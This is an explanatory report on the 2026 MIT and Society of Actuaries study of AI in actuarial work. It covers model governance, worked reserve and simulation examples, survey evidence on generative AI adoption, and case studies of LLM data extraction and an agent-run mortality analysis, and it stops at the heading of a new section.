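# The 2026 MIT and Society of Actuaries study on AI in actuarial work: why governance lags adoption

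## How actuarial models work and how they are governed

Actuaries estimate the cost of uncertain future events, mainly for insurers and pension plans. Most of their estimates come from models, which turn data and assumptions into a figure such as the price of a policy. A wrong figure can do harm for years before anyone notices, so insurers and regulators have rules and roles for listing, testing, approving and monitoring models. These arrangements are called model governance.

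Actuaries have also begun to use generative AI, which produces text, code or other content. In December 2026 the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced an exploratory study of AI in actuarial work. The trade press article *Actuarial AI governance is lagging as adoption accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reported one of the study's findings, that adoption is accelerating while governance frameworks "built for deterministic models" are straining under the output of generative AI. To judge that claim, readers need to know something about what the frameworks check and what kind of model they were designed for.

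### What actuaries produce and who relies on it

An insurer sets its prices before it knows what its claims will cost, so it needs an actuary to estimate that cost. Later it needs a reserve, the money it sets aside for claims it expects to pay. Actuaries also carry out valuations, which estimate the present value of long-term promises such as pensions and life insurance policies, and they sometimes sign a formal opinion on whether a figure is reasonable.

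Other people then act on these figures, often without being able to recalculate them. In *Governance of Models*, a chapter of the International Actuarial Association's handbook on risk, Howes, Perrott and colleagues (2023) list managers, boards, regulators and rating agencies among those who depend on insurers' models. They add that users once assumed the actuary's results were sound, but insurers now have to show formally that they are managing the risk of error.

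Reserves are usually an insurer's largest liabilities, as Edie points out in *How (and Why) to Read a Statement of Actuarial Opinion*, so they get particular attention. An insurer with reserves of 600 and capital of 200 loses 30% of that capital if the reserves turn out 10% too low. US insurers must therefore include a qualified actuary's signed opinion on certain reserves in their annual financial statement. In draft guidance, the state regulators' joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2026), treats the opinion and the report behind it as tools for protecting consumers.

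### A reserve worked by hand

Insurers pay many claims long after the accident. To estimate future payments, actuaries often look at how an earlier year's payments grew and assume the same growth will happen again. This method is called the development technique, or chain ladder. Friedland's *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques* lists it among the most frequently used methods for estimating unpaid claims, as quoted at the start of *Chapter 7* of the manual for chainladder-python, a reserving software package.

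Take an insurer with two years of business. The figures are invented and could be in millions of dollars.

| Year of accident | Paid after 12 months | Paid after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 150 |
| Year 2 | 120 | 180 (estimate) |

Payments for year 1 grew from 100 to 150, a factor of 1.5. Payments for year 2 are 120 so far, so their expected total is 120 × 1.5 = 180. The reserve is the part still unpaid, 180 − 120 = 60. For simplicity, the example assumes every claim is settled after 24 months.

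A second actuary can check this calculation line by line. She traces 100, 150 and 120 back to the payment records and confirms that each covers the right accidents over the right number of months. She divides 150 by 100, multiplies 120 by the result and subtracts the 120 already paid. If she doesn't get 60, one of them has made a mistake, and they can find the line where it happened.

Her harder task is to question the factor. Suppose the claims department hired staff in year 2 and now pays faster, so that 120 is already 80% of the final bill, whereas 100 was only two-thirds of it in year 1. The total is then 150 and the reserve should be 30, half of what the sheet shows, even though the sheet's arithmetic is correct. Howes and colleagues separate checking that the working model carries out its design, sometimes called verification, from conceptual validation, which means asking whether the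 design suits the purpose. A real table has many more years with different factors, and the actuary has to choose among them. The choice is a judgement, but it is recorded in a cell where the second actuary can see and challenge it.

### Deterministic, stochastic and generative systems

The reserve sheet is a deterministic model. A speaker at a Society of Actuaries session on stochastic modelling explained that with the same formula and the same data, "you'll never have a different result coming out".

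Such a model gives a single number, with no indication of how far off it might be. Stochastic models simulate chance to produce a range. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Chapter 14 Loss Reserving* presents the chain ladder as only the starting point for such methods. For the reserve above, an actuary might let the factor fall anywhere between 1.4 and 1.6 with equal probability. If U is a random number between 0 and 1, the factor is 1.4 + 0.2U and the reserve is 48 + 24U, which ranges from 48 to 72.

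The randomness in these models is artificial, however, because computers generally make "random" numbers by applying a fixed rule to a starting number, called the seed. *Chapter 6 Simulation*, from the open textbook *Loss Data Analytics*, gives a small example in which the rule is to multiply the last number by 3, add 2, and keep the remainder after dividing by 15. From a seed of 1, the rule produces 5, 2, 8 and 11, and dividing each of these by 15 gives four values of U. Put into the formula above, these values give reserves of 56, 51.2, 60.8 and 65.6. Anyone who uses the same seed and rule will get the same four reserves in the same order. Commercial software uses better rules and runs far more simulations, but the same seed still gives the same results. *Setup stochastic calculations* (Ethoré, 2022) explains, for instance, that users of the actuarial package Milliman Mind can lock the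 seed to reproduce a calculation.

*Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (Hatzesberger and Nonneman, 2025) distinguishes traditional AI, which predicts an outcome from input data, from generative AI, which uses the data to create something new. The main type of generative AI in actuarial work is the large language model (LLM). An LLM breaks text into words or parts of words and calculates a probability for each one that could come next. It picks one, usually with an element of chance, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. It learns to calculate these probabilities by training on a huge body of text.

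An LLM asked twice why the reserve for year 2 is 60 may stress the growth in claims the first time and slow payment the second. Hatzesberger and Nonneman warn that outputs can vary even when the inputs are identical, for reasons that range from the sampling settings to the computer's arithmetic. In one case study, they had an LLM extract the injured body part and the cause of injury from written descriptions of 3,000 synthetic workers' compensation claims. To work around the variation, they saved the raw answers, then sorted them with a fixed list of rules into 8 body regions and 13 causes. Another actuary can repeat every step after the saved answers exactly, but may get different answers if she runs the LLM again.

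This makes "deterministic" a slightly misleading word for what the older frameworks require. Taken literally, it would exclude simulation, which regulators do govern. A good example is the generator of economic scenarios that US life insurers use to calculate reserves and capital. The firm Conning supplies the scenario files, which contain 10,000 simulated futures for interest rates, share prices and bond returns. NAIC's *Generator of Economic Scenarios (GOES) Model Governance Framework* applies a full set of controls to this stochastic model, and several of them depend on exact repetition. Conning runs the same simulation in the old and new versions of the software and tests whether the results are identical. When NAIC sought comments on its 2024 draft, one reviewer, Matt Cheung, asked whether the seeding stayed the same from month to month, so that identical starting conditions would produce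 identical scenarios.

In this debate, "deterministic" means "repeatable". A model that relies heavily on random numbers can still qualify if someone has kept the inputs, the seed and the software version.

### The governance cycle

Howes and colleagues define model risk as the risk of harm from relying on a model that is flawed or misused. Governance is meant to assure users that somebody understands that risk and is managing it. Insurers organise this work differently, but guidance from several countries includes much the same steps. One of the most recent examples is *Guideline E-23* (2025) from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), Canada's federal regulator of banks and insurers. It takes effect in May 2027 and separates the roles of a model's owner, developer, reviewer, approver and user, though an owner may also be the developer or the user.

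| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A survey of the models in use, including those from vendors | An entry with a version, an owner, approved uses and known limits |
| Risk rating | The model's purpose, complexity and financial weight | A grade, such as high, medium or low, that sets the amount of checking |
| Independent validation | The model, its data, its assumptions and the developer's tests | A report with findings and a recommendation |
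| Approval | The validation report and the proposed rating | Permission to use the model for a stated purpose, perhaps with limits |
| Documentation | The developer's data, methods, judgements and instructions | A file from which somebody else can run the model |
| Change control | A request to alter code, data or parameters | A tested new version, with the old one kept |
| Monitoring | Actual results, and thresholds set in advance | Confirmation that the model still works, or a new review |
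| Sign-off | A particular result and the evidence behind it | A result for which a named person takes responsibility |

The order is not strict, and documentation goes on throughout.

The inventory entry for the reserve sheet would be a short list of its name, version number, owner, type of insurance covered and last review date. OSFI also asks for its data sources and any other models it depends on. This assumes that a model is a distinct object with a clear scope, so that someone can say, for example, that version 3 of the sheet only estimates motor claims.

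The risk rating determines how closely people scrutinize the later steps. Howes and colleagues base the rating on materiality (how much depends on the result), complexity and stability, while OSFI's list of factors includes the model's degree of autonomy and its effect on customers. NAIC rates all the models in its scenario framework as high risk because they are complex, an error could be costly and the whole life insurance industry relies on them. The reviewer Connie Tang, commenting on the 2024 draft, objected that it justified "high" without defining "medium" or "low". On any scale, the person assigning the rating has to know in advance what people will use the model for. OSFI expects the rating to be reassessed when that use changes materially.

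Howes and colleagues consider independent validation probably the most important safeguard. People who did not build the model examine it, ideally by running a separate model in parallel or, failing that, by recalculating parts of it. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Model Governance* (2021) calls for validation of data, methods, assumptions, calculations and outputs, and for a validation owner with the authority to get problems fixed. Independence has practical limits because the only people who understand a complicated insurance model may work closely with those who built it. Howes and colleagues accept a compromise in which an independent team designs and oversees the tests and less independent staff carry them out.

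Parallel calculation helps reveal errors. If the second actuary gets 62 where the first got 60, at least one of them has made a mistake. Two simulations with different seeds will not match to the last digit, but the likely size of the difference can be calculated. With 10,000 draws from the formula 48 + 24U, the two average reserves would typically differ by 0.1 or less. With the same seed and the same software, they should not differ at all. Validators therefore rely on either one right answer or a known margin around it. They also need to see inside the model, which is already difficult with vendors' products. Howes and colleagues note that users may not have access to the design, code or assumptions of such products, and then need other ways to establish that the results are fit for purpose.

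The reviewer makes a recommendation, and a person or committee with the necessary authority decides whether to approve the model. OSFI lets approvers accept a model with known weaknesses if other safeguards compensate for them. Approvers have evidence only from tested cases and must infer from it how the model will perform in future cases. That inference is fairly safe when the model only does a division, a multiplication and a subtraction, but it becomes less safe as the range of possible inputs grows.

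Good documentation covers more than the formula. OSFI wants developers to record how to set up and run the model, its assumptions and restrictions, and which experts' judgement affected the output. Howes and colleagues add "auditability", which includes tracking versions and being able to "go back and replicate model results". An auditor can replicate the reserve sheet's result from a written record of the three payment figures and the rule for choosing the factor. For a simulation, the record must also include the seed and software version.

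Change control protects that record when the model changes. In its *Model Governance Checklist* (2019), the American Academy of Actuaries asks whether a company has clearly separated the responsibilities for developing, maintaining, running and changing its models. Conning requires one sign-off to move a new version from development to testing, another to confirm the tests, and a third to confirm the move into live use. The firm fixes bugs or adds features roughly every month, but clients can stay on an older version. The NAIC considers moving to a new one as part of its annual review, and if the new version alters the scenarios, the regulators meet to decide what to do. This is workable because users control when their model changes, and rerunning old cases shows whether the change made any difference.

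Monitoring starts once real results arrive. Suppose year 2 has paid 189 after 24 months, 5% more than the expected 180. If the insurer's threshold for a review is 3%, the actuary has to find out whether claims have become more expensive or whether 1.5 was a poor factor from the start. NAIC's framework includes a yearly report comparing the scenarios with actual market results. Dale Hall, writing in the AI Bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2026), describes this work as familiar to a profession that "laboriously checks and rechecks model parameters" and updates its assumptions as experience emerges. It is familiar because actuaries can eventually compare each forecast with an actual figure in the same units.

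Sign-off attaches a name to the result. For the monthly scenarios, Conning initials each control on a form. NAIC staff calculate their own statistics before confirming by email that the files are ready to post, and they keep the review papers for at least five years. For an insurer's reserves, the appointed actuary signs the opinion, which regulators expect to be consistent with the supporting report and working papers. Few signatories repeat every calculation, but they sign on the understanding that they could, and that a regulator who asked years later about the 60 could follow the papers back to the same figure.

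## What the MIT and Society of Actuaries study did and found

On 1 December 2026, the Society of Actuaries (2026) announced that its Research Institute and MIT FutureTech had released the first report of the Foresight Project. According to the announcement's title, the report is about AI and the future of the actuarial profession.

The Society of Actuaries (SOA) trains, examines and represents actuaries. In *Leading Through Change*, his farewell message as chief executive, Greg Heidrich says it has more than 35,000 members and calls it the world's largest actuarial organisation. The SOA opened its Research Institute in September 2021. At the launch, it promised objective, peer-reviewed research, and also research that "elevates actuaries as leaders in measuring and managing risk", according to Insurance Journal's *Society of Actuaries Launches Research Arm* (2021).

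MIT FutureTech uses computer science and economics to study computing and AI. Neil Thompson founded it in 2019 and directs it, according to his MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy staff profile, *Neil Thompson*. In its mission statement, FutureTech says its most valuable contributions include measuring how fast new capabilities emerge and working out what their adoption will mean.

Heidrich, who stepped down in May 2026, wrote that the SOA was paying for a partnership with MIT out of its innovation fund. He doesn't name the Foresight Project, but this is very probably the same work. He gives the partnership three subjects:

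- how actuaries are taking up AI tools
- what new risks are emerging and how to reduce them
- how AI will change the supply of actuaries and the demand for them

His message also explains why the SOA cares about adoption, risk and jobs. He sees many actuaries adopting AI early, though few business leaders can yet document meaningful returns on their AI spending. In an SOA survey, nearly 70% of life insurance executives rated technology as their most serious risk over the next three years or more, and they were particularly worried about AI and cyberattacks. Fewer students in the United States and Canada are choosing actuarial science, while AI is taking over work that employers used to give new recruits.

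The SOA therefore has a stake in the answers. Actuaries specialise in checking models, so they benefit from a finding that AI needs more checking. But they also run many of the existing controls, so a finding that those controls are under strain does not flatter them.

### "Lagging" and "straining"

Rosanes's article appeared the day after the announcement. Its headline describes governance as "lagging as adoption accelerates", but its summary mentions neither a lag nor an acceleration. The summary describes the existing frameworks only as "straining" and contains no figures.

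Lag and strain are different problems. A lag is a matter of speed, so an insurer with 40 AI tools waiting for validation can clear the queue by hiring more validators. Strain can arise because the validation method doesn't suit the tools. If the validators' main test is to run a tool again and compare the results, and the tool writes something different each time, more validators will only produce more results that don't match. An insurer that took the headline literally might spend its money on more validators when it needs a different test.

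People at the SOA had described the problem of fit well before the study came out. At a seminar in Toronto in December 2025, Bernice Lim, Dean Rootenberg and Ben Marshall asked what would happen if insurers governed generative AI like a new employee. The SOA Research Institute (2026) summarised their argument in the January issue of its AI Bulletin. They suggested that traditional governance lists, rates and validates static tools, whereas generative AI behaves more like a member of staff. An employer hires against set criteria and then supervises the work, rather than testing a recruit only once. Speakers at another session asked who is accountable for outputs that vary.

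Dale Hall, the Institute's managing director of research, made a similar point in the March issue, writing that traditional validation approaches "don't always map cleanly" to generative models (SOA Research Institute, 2026). At the time, the Institute had 16 AI projects under way, several on governance.

So the finding about strain was not a surprise. It adds new evidence to what Hall and the Toronto speakers had already said if insurers who took no part in those discussions had the same difficulty. It adds much less if the researchers mostly heard from people who attended the Toronto discussions, because that would largely be counting the same evidence twice.

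### What exploratory research can establish

When researchers don't yet know enough about a subject to decide what to count, they often start by asking people with experience to describe what they see. The Institute does a lot of this. Four of the seven entries for January to July 2026 in the Society of Actuaries' publication list, *Actuarial Innovation & Technology Research Reports*, are expert panels, roundtables or collections of essays.

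In a separate project, the SOA Research Institute (2025) brought together 13 people in March 2025 for a two-hour discussion of generative AI. Four worked for insurers or reinsurers, three for technology vendors and six for consulting companies. The published summary doesn't attribute comments to anyone, which the Institute hoped would encourage candour.

Suppose one of the four insurance staff had described an AI tool that gave two different explanations of the same reserve, and a validator who didn't know which one to test. Readers would learn that this happens in at least one company and what it looks like. One reliable case is enough to refute the claim that the old framework works everywhere. It would also give later researchers a specific problem to include in surveys, which can only count problems their designers have thought of.

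A count of how many of the 13 panelists said governance was struggling would tell readers very little about how common the problem is. If nine had said so, that would be 69% of the panel, but the nine could be every vendor and consultant and none of the insurers. Even if all 13 had come from insurers picked at random, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 91% (the 95% confidence interval). Because the panelists are anonymous, readers also can't tell whether a complaint came from someone who runs the controls or someone who sells a replacement for them.

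Causes are also hard to establish, because people who live with a problem can usually describe it well but may be wrong about why it happens. A validation team that is months behind on its AI tools might blame the tools' variable output. If it is just as far behind on its spreadsheets, a staff shortage is the more likely reason. Finding out would take a different sort of study, one that compares delays for AI tools and spreadsheets across a number of insurers.

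### What a claim of lag would need

To show that governance lags behind adoption, researchers need to measure both on at least two dates. The answer can depend on which measures they choose. The table tracks 100 imaginary insurers.

| | First date | Second date |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers using generative AI in actuarial work | 20 | 50 |
| Users that test its output adequately | 10 | 30 |
| Users that do not | 10 | 20 |
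| Share of users that test adequately | 50% | 60% |

Adoption has grown by 150% and adequate testing by 200%, so governance is catching up, but the number of insurers using AI without adequate tests has doubled. A reader worried about the total harm from bad figures can correctly call this a lag, based on the third row, while one judging how well the typical user behaves can correctly call it progress, based on the fourth.

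Supporting the word "accelerates" requires three measurements of adoption, because two can show that it grew but not that it is growing faster than before.

Each measure also needs the same definition at every date. For adoption, researchers could count users or place companies on a scale of stages like the one presented in Toronto, which ran from "Rejecting" to "Optimizing". Governance is harder to measure. If researchers only ask whether an insurer has an AI policy, all 50 users in the table might answer yes, and the results would show no lag even though 20 of them can't test what their tools produce. It would be better to ask for evidence. At the Toronto seminar, June Quah of the reinsurer Munich Re and Jonathan Polon of the analytics firm SigmaSight listed what insurers should have in place when AI reads health records for underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms). The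 list includes documentation, defined inputs and outputs, validation evidence, and plans for changes, monitoring and breakdowns. A researcher could ask to see each item for each tool and count how many the insurer can produce.

Survey results on AI adoption can also depend on who answers. *Insurance C-suites see far more AI progress than senior managers do* (Insurance Business, October 2026) reported on a survey of 463 insurance executives by the asset manager BlackRock. Top executives and the managers one level below them differed by 22 percentage points on how far AI had come. A survey that reached mostly managers the first time and mostly chief executives the second could therefore record a large rise in adoption even if nothing had changed.

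Many of the available figures capture only one point in time. Carrier Management (2026) reported in May that 41% of more than 150 insurers and underwriting agencies surveyed said they were actively using AI across core business areas. The article describes insurers as "rapidly deploying AI", but a single survey can't show how quickly use is growing. The figure also covers all kinds of AI across the whole business, so it is little guide to the use of generative AI in actuarial departments. The member survey that the SOA Research Institute (2025) intends to repeat over many years is better suited to tracking adoption. Tracking governance would require returning to the same insurers with the same list and asking again to see the evidence.

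## How far actuaries have adopted generative AI

The Institute ran the first wave of its member survey in summer 2025, and the results are probably the most direct public evidence of how actuaries use AI. Alaimo (2025), in *SOA Member AI Survey*, reported 518 responses to a questionnaire sent to members worldwide but gave no response rate. If all of the SOA's roughly 35,000 members received the questionnaire, about 1.5% answered.

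Ingram, in *AI Meets AW (Actuarial Wisdom)*, summarized the result as about 80% of respondents using AI, mostly for fewer than five hours a week. That figure is based on a count Alaimo gave in the SOA Research Institute's January 2026 bulletin, in which 96 respondents spent no time with AI and the other 422 (81%) spent at least some.

The 81% is an upper limit on the share of respondents who used generative AI at work, because Alaimo asked how many hours a week members spent "learning about and/or using" AI or machine learning at work. An actuary who only watched a webinar counted, and so did one who fits machine learning models to claims data but never uses a chatbot. When asked how they spent the time, a few of the 422 wrote that they avoided AI.

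| Hours a week on AI or machine learning | 10 years' experience or less | More than 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 18.2% |
| Under 5 | 57.3% | 63.4% |
| 5 to 10 | 10.7% | 13.1% |
| 11 to 20 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Over 20 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Alaimo was surprised that junior actuaries were less engaged than senior ones. But the percentages imply that the junior group had only about 75 people, so chance alone could produce a gap of that size. A firmer result is that fewer than one in five respondents in each group spent five hours a week or more.

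Most respondents (61% to 69%) said their employer encouraged self-directed learning, while 27% to 28% had formal training and about 30% had no formal support. Alaimo didn't ask whether employers had a policy on AI, so the evidence on policies comes from written comments. Some respondents described review boards and steering committees, and others said their employer blocked AI altogether.

When asked where they got their information on AI governance, respondents could tick several answers, and 37% of the senior group and 49% of the junior group ticked "wait and see". This is consistent with governance lagging use, but it describes what individuals were doing at one date, not what controls their employers had.

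When Alaimo asked about risks, senior actuaries most often chose bias in data and models (68%), and junior actuaries most often chose ethics and the ability to explain results (64% each). Accuracy wasn't on the list, but false results and invented citations made up about 41% of the concerns respondents wrote in. Some also mentioned poor reproducibility, which is central to the claim about strained governance.

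### Who answered

The 518 members chose to answer a survey about AI, so the 81% could be off by far more than the margin of about 3 percentage points that a random sample of that size would have.

The survey probably overstates AI use, though nobody can say by how much, because the members most likely to be missing are those who had no interest either way. It drew 422 users and 96 non-users. If only half of 35,000 members spent any time on AI, the survey would still have drawn those numbers if 2.4% of users and 0.55% of non-users had replied. Users would need to be a little over four times as likely to answer, which is quite possible when the survey is about something they use. Committed opponents also had a reason to reply, and about a fifth of the 99 people who left a general comment on AI's role were strongly against it.

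The sample was also lopsided in ways Alaimo could measure. About 83% of respondents had more than ten years' experience, and 85% worked in North America. More than half worked in life insurance or health. Only about 4% worked in general insurance or property and casualty insurance, the branch that sets reserves for motor claims, so the survey provides very little evidence about AI in that work.

### Is adoption accelerating?

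The 2025 survey was the first of its kind, so there is no earlier survey to compare it with. The SOA Research Institute invited members to take a second one in March 2026, but does not appear to have published the results by early December.

Some other groups of workers do have adoption figures for two dates. Ingram cites a Gallup poll in which 45% of employed people, across all occupations, said in late 2025 that they used AI for work, up from around 30% a year earlier.

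The Society of Pension Professionals surveyed the British pensions industry in 2025 and 2026. Actuarial Post's *AI to improve efficiency and expand access to guidance* (2026) reports that 100% of pension firms were using AI by the second survey. Matthew Giles, a member of the society's council, called this "a remarkable shift in a short space of time" in Actuarial Post's *AI usage is now universal across the pensions industry* (2026). The share of respondents who saw organisational nervousness as the biggest barrier fell from 39% to 21%.

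In the first survey, 29% of respondents saw no significant barrier to widespread adoption, according to Actuarial Post's *Survey confirms widespread pensions industry take up of AI*. In the second, 11% saw no barrier provided that firms managed AI well. Different wording may explain the drop, but firms may also have discovered the difficulties only once they started using the tools.

An adoption figure of 100% cannot rise, so it cannot show further growth. A firm where one person uses a chatbot also counts the same as a firm that uses AI in every valuation. To track further growth, researchers would have to measure how much each firm uses AI and for what.

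Both series show that adoption is growing, but neither is specific to actuaries, and neither has the third date needed to show acceleration. The claim in Rosanes's headline that adoption "accelerates" is plausible, but the public figures from outside the MIT study are not enough to confirm it.

Even a longer series could mislead if the mix of respondents changed. The BlackRock survey found a 22-point gap between top executives and the managers below them, which suggests how large the effect could be. BlackRock's *Different by Design* (2026) describes the 463 respondents as insurance investment professionals from 31 countries who oversee more than $24 trillion, so their answers are weak evidence about actuarial departments.

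If top executives made up a quarter of respondents one year and three-quarters the next, a 22-point gap between their answers and those of managers would raise the overall figure by 11 points, even if no company had changed anything. The rise in Gallup's poll was only about 15 points. One possible reason for such a gap is that executives hear about budgets and pilot projects, while managers see which tools their staff use. If so, an adoption figure based on executives' answers may partly measure plans.

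The SOA's own survey has a milder version of the problem. If the second wave included equal numbers of junior and senior actuaries, and neither group's behavior had changed since 2025, the share spending time on AI would fall by about 3 percentage points.

### What actuaries use the tools for

The consequences of adoption depend on how closely the output is tied to a financial result. Most of the uses Alaimo recorded were not closely tied to one. Among senior respondents who spent time on AI, 60% used it for learning or brainstorming, 54% for writing or interpreting documents and 29% for generating code. His list of uses did not include calculating a price or a reserve.

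Summarising is usually the use furthest from the actuary's decisions. Mark Spong, an actuary who studies mortality, gives typical examples in the SOA Research Institute's *2025 AI* (2025), a collection of eight essays by people working with the tools. Actuaries upload a long document and ask questions about it, or turn meeting transcripts into notes. A bad summary can mislead an actuary who is choosing an assumption, but the actuary still makes the choice.

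Drafting is closer to the actuary's figures, because reports and model documentation explain those figures to the people who rely on them. In the January bulletin, Carlos Arocha considers generative AI a strong candidate when the output is mainly text and a reviewer can check every number against an official table, but he would not let it produce the official numbers.

Code does produce numbers, but validators can test it much as they would test the reserve sheet. Although an LLM may write a different program each time, an ordinary calculation in a saved program will give the same answer on every run. One of Hatzesberger and Nonneman's case studies relies on this repeatability. They had a group of AI agents (LLMs that can take actions such as running code) translate an actuarial program from one programming language to another and compare the translation's results with those of the original.

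Nii Amoo Decardi Nelson, an actuarial intern, got mixed results from an AI tool. Nelson first used it to simplify a workbook of more than 60 tabs used to price group life insurance. The tool made up some of the pricing factors, and after hours of corrections Nelson decided it would be quicker to build the model by hand. The tool then did an excellent job of writing a program that displays a workbook's formulas as a network, so that a user can click on a cell and see what feeds into it. Nelson knew exactly what that program should do and could see whether it worked.

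Data that an LLM extracts from a document can go straight into a calculation. In the May 2026 bulletin, Hatzesberger and Nonneman tested how well five LLMs could extract capital ratios, the interest rates used to discount future payments, and financial strength ratings from the annual reports of the insurers AXA, Generali and Zurich. The researchers collected the 45 correct values by hand beforehand, then ran every combination of model, insurer and subject 20 times, for a total of 900 extractions. All five models got every capital ratio and discount rate right. Their pass rates on the financial strength ratings ranged from 67% to 100%, mainly because the smaller models sometimes confused a holding company with its insurance subsidiaries.

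### Predicting claim costs from injury descriptions

In their workers' compensation study, Hatzesberger and Nonneman went beyond extraction and fed the extracted data into a model that predicts what each claim will cost. They first trained a baseline model on the ordinary columns of the claims table, such as age, wages and marital status, without the written descriptions of the accidents. The baseline used gradient boosting, a machine learning method that adds together many small decision trees.

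The LLM (GPT-4o mini) used those descriptions to fill in three new columns: the main body part injured, the cause, and the number of body parts involved. Its answers contained 224 different names for body parts and 175 for causes, which the authors sorted into categories using fixed rules. To check the result, they labelled 100 claims themselves. The LLM's answers led to the right category for 91% of the body parts and 83% of the causes.

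Finally, they trained a second gradient boosting model on the old and new columns together, and tested both models on the 20% of claims they had set aside. The table shows the results. The models predict the logarithm of the cost because a few claims are far larger than the rest.

| Result on the claims set aside | Ordinary columns only | With the LLM's columns |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error (root mean squared error) | 1.345 | 1.101 |
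| Share of variation explained (R²) | 0.224 | 0.481 |

If these are natural logarithms, a typical prediction was wrong by a factor of about 3.8 before and about 3.0 after. That is a clear improvement, though the predictions are still a poor guide to any single claim. The improvement also held up across 30 other ways of splitting the data. The LLM got roughly one cause in six wrong, but its output evidently still helped.

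The claims in this test were synthetic, and real descriptions may be messier. The baseline had no access to the text, so the gain reflects the value of the descriptions as well as the LLM's skill at reading them.

This design is appealing for governance because the LLM only fills in three columns, which the authors saved, and a conventional model predicts the cost. A validator can test that model in the usual way and needs a new kind of test only for the columns.

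### A mortality study run by an agent

Spong handed over much more of the work to an LLM. His essay describes an experience study, in which actuaries examine what happened to a group of policyholders, in this case how many died and why the number changed. He did the study in 2023 with an LLM connected to a Python notebook, a document for writing and running code. The LLM could write and run code, read the output, correct its errors and decide what to try next.

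The data were simulated. Spong had created them for an SOA case study competition, with built-in relationships of the sort that life insurers find in their own records. He told the LLM he had heard that mortality had increased, and asked it to find the cause and write up the findings for actuaries. The work then went roughly as follows:

1. The LLM plotted deaths by calendar year and confirmed the increase.
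2. It checked whether the mix of policyholders had changed, and found clear shifts in six of the ten variables.
3. It compared mortality between groups within each variable, and noticed that several of the variables were strongly correlated.
4. It suggested regression, a method for separating such overlapping effects. Spong agreed and asked what was driving the increase apart from age.
5. It fitted dozens of regressions, first adding variables one at a time and then starting with all of them and removing them. Both routes ended at the same model.
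6. At Spong's request, it divided the increase among the causes and then wrote the report.

It attributed 75% of the increase to policyholders getting older, 20% to a rising share of men and 10% to a shift between risk classes. Calendar year accounted for minus 5%, meaning mortality was falling slightly after adjusting for the other changes.

Suppose, for example, that 2 in every 1,000 younger policyholders die each year, and 20 in every 1,000 older ones. If 80% are younger, the overall rate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 per 1,000. Later, both rates fall by a tenth, to 1.8 and 18, but only 60% of policyholders are now younger. The overall rate becomes 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 18 = 8.28 per 1,000. Overall mortality has risen by almost half, although it has fallen in both groups. An insurer that missed this might raise its prices for everyone.

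The agent therefore avoided an important mistake, but it is harder to judge how well it did beyond that. Spong points out that he could assess the analysis objectively because he had built the relationships into the data, but his essay does not compare the 75%, 20%, 10% and minus 5% with the true contributions. The published dialogue is also condensed and edited. Spong says hallucination was not a problem because he could inspect and run the code, but he also says he started the project without knowing any Python. A reviewer new to Python can see that code runs but will struggle to tell whether it does the right thing.

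Two years later, Spong wrote that he was still "stuck" using AI to write small pieces of code. He asked Pierre Brunelle, a co-founder of the company that had made the notebook, why such tools weren't widespread. Brunelle cited the risk of exposing confidential data, the effort of redesigning workflows, unpredictable running costs, and the need for an analysis that others can audit and reproduce before an actuary signs off on it.

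The technology was no longer the obstacle. At an SOA conference in 2025, Brittany Lee and Shirly Wang demonstrated a similar system they had built on a commercial platform without writing code. To determine whether a company had enough long-term care claims to draw reliable conclusions by age and gender, one agent looked up the industry's criteria in research papers, another counted the claims in the company's tables, and a third compared the two and wrote the answer.

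Brunelle's list suggests that governance can limit adoption as well as lag behind it. Actuaries can start using a tool for summaries and emails long before anyone writes rules for it, but the lack of an accepted way to audit an analysis that leads to a signed figure can stop them from using AI for that work. More than half of the AI users in Alaimo's survey likewise named regulatory and compliance risk as a barrier to wider use in their organisation.

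Some actuaries expect AI to play a larger part in actuarial calculations. When the SOA Research Institute (2026) asked contributors to its bulletin which areas AI would change most, all of them chose data collection and cleansing, 69% chose experience analysis and 46% chose routine reserving. The contributors were a small group of people who write about AI, and their answers were forecasts.

### How much time AI saves

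Among the AI users in Alaimo's survey, 80% of senior actuaries and 87% of junior ones said AI saved them time. No more than 19% in either group said it improved accuracy. The survey had no question about how much time they saved, and nobody timed their work.

The larger claims come from people describing their own projects. In another of the 2025 essays, Niranjan Rajandran says that his pricing team cut its data preparation from three weeks to three days. The team used a machine learning pipeline, so the example may have little bearing on generative AI. Staff were also losing their feel for the data because of the automation, so the lead actuary now takes the team through the oddities of each dataset before they run a model. Rajandran doesn't say whether the three days include those sessions.

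Insurance executives estimate that generative AI speeds up coding by 30% to 50%, according to a press release from the software company SAS, *New Economist Impact report finds AI is reshaping insurance*. Even if they are right, the time an actuary saves depends on how much they code. Someone who codes for eight hours a week, and now needs 30% to 50% less time for it, saves between 2.4 and 4 hours, minus any extra time spent checking the code.

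Shane Leib, an actuary who teaches at the University of Notre Dame, doubts that such estimates mean much. His article in the Society of Actuaries Research Institute's bulletin for May 2026 relies on a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that studies the capabilities of AI. METR had experienced software developers do real tasks on large programs they knew well, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

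Leib argues that actuaries are even more exposed to this illusion. Much of what they need to know about an old model is in colleagues' heads, where an AI tool can't find it. A wrong reserve can look reasonable, so someone has to prove that the output is right and be able to explain it to a regulator. Checking a draft may use up the time AI saved in writing it. He is happy for actuaries to use AI freely on low-risk tasks such as meeting notes and change logs, but wants them to use it only as a cross-check when they set assumptions.

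He offers no timings of actuarial work, and programmers are an imperfect substitute for actuaries. AI coding tools have also improved a great deal since the experiment, so the 19% slowdown is a poor estimate of the effect today. The developers' misjudgement is a bigger problem for the evidence on time saved, because almost all the figures for actuaries depend on similar impressions. The developers had just finished the tasks and still got the direction of the effect wrong.

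Leib proposes timing real actuarial tasks from start to finish, including review and rework. Suppose a reserve report takes four hours to write and one to review. With AI, the draft takes one hour, but the review takes two and a half, and fixing an error found in the audit takes another two. The total rises from 5 hours to 5.5. A team that timed only the drafting would record a saving of three hours.

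## Why tests for repeatable models fall short on AI output

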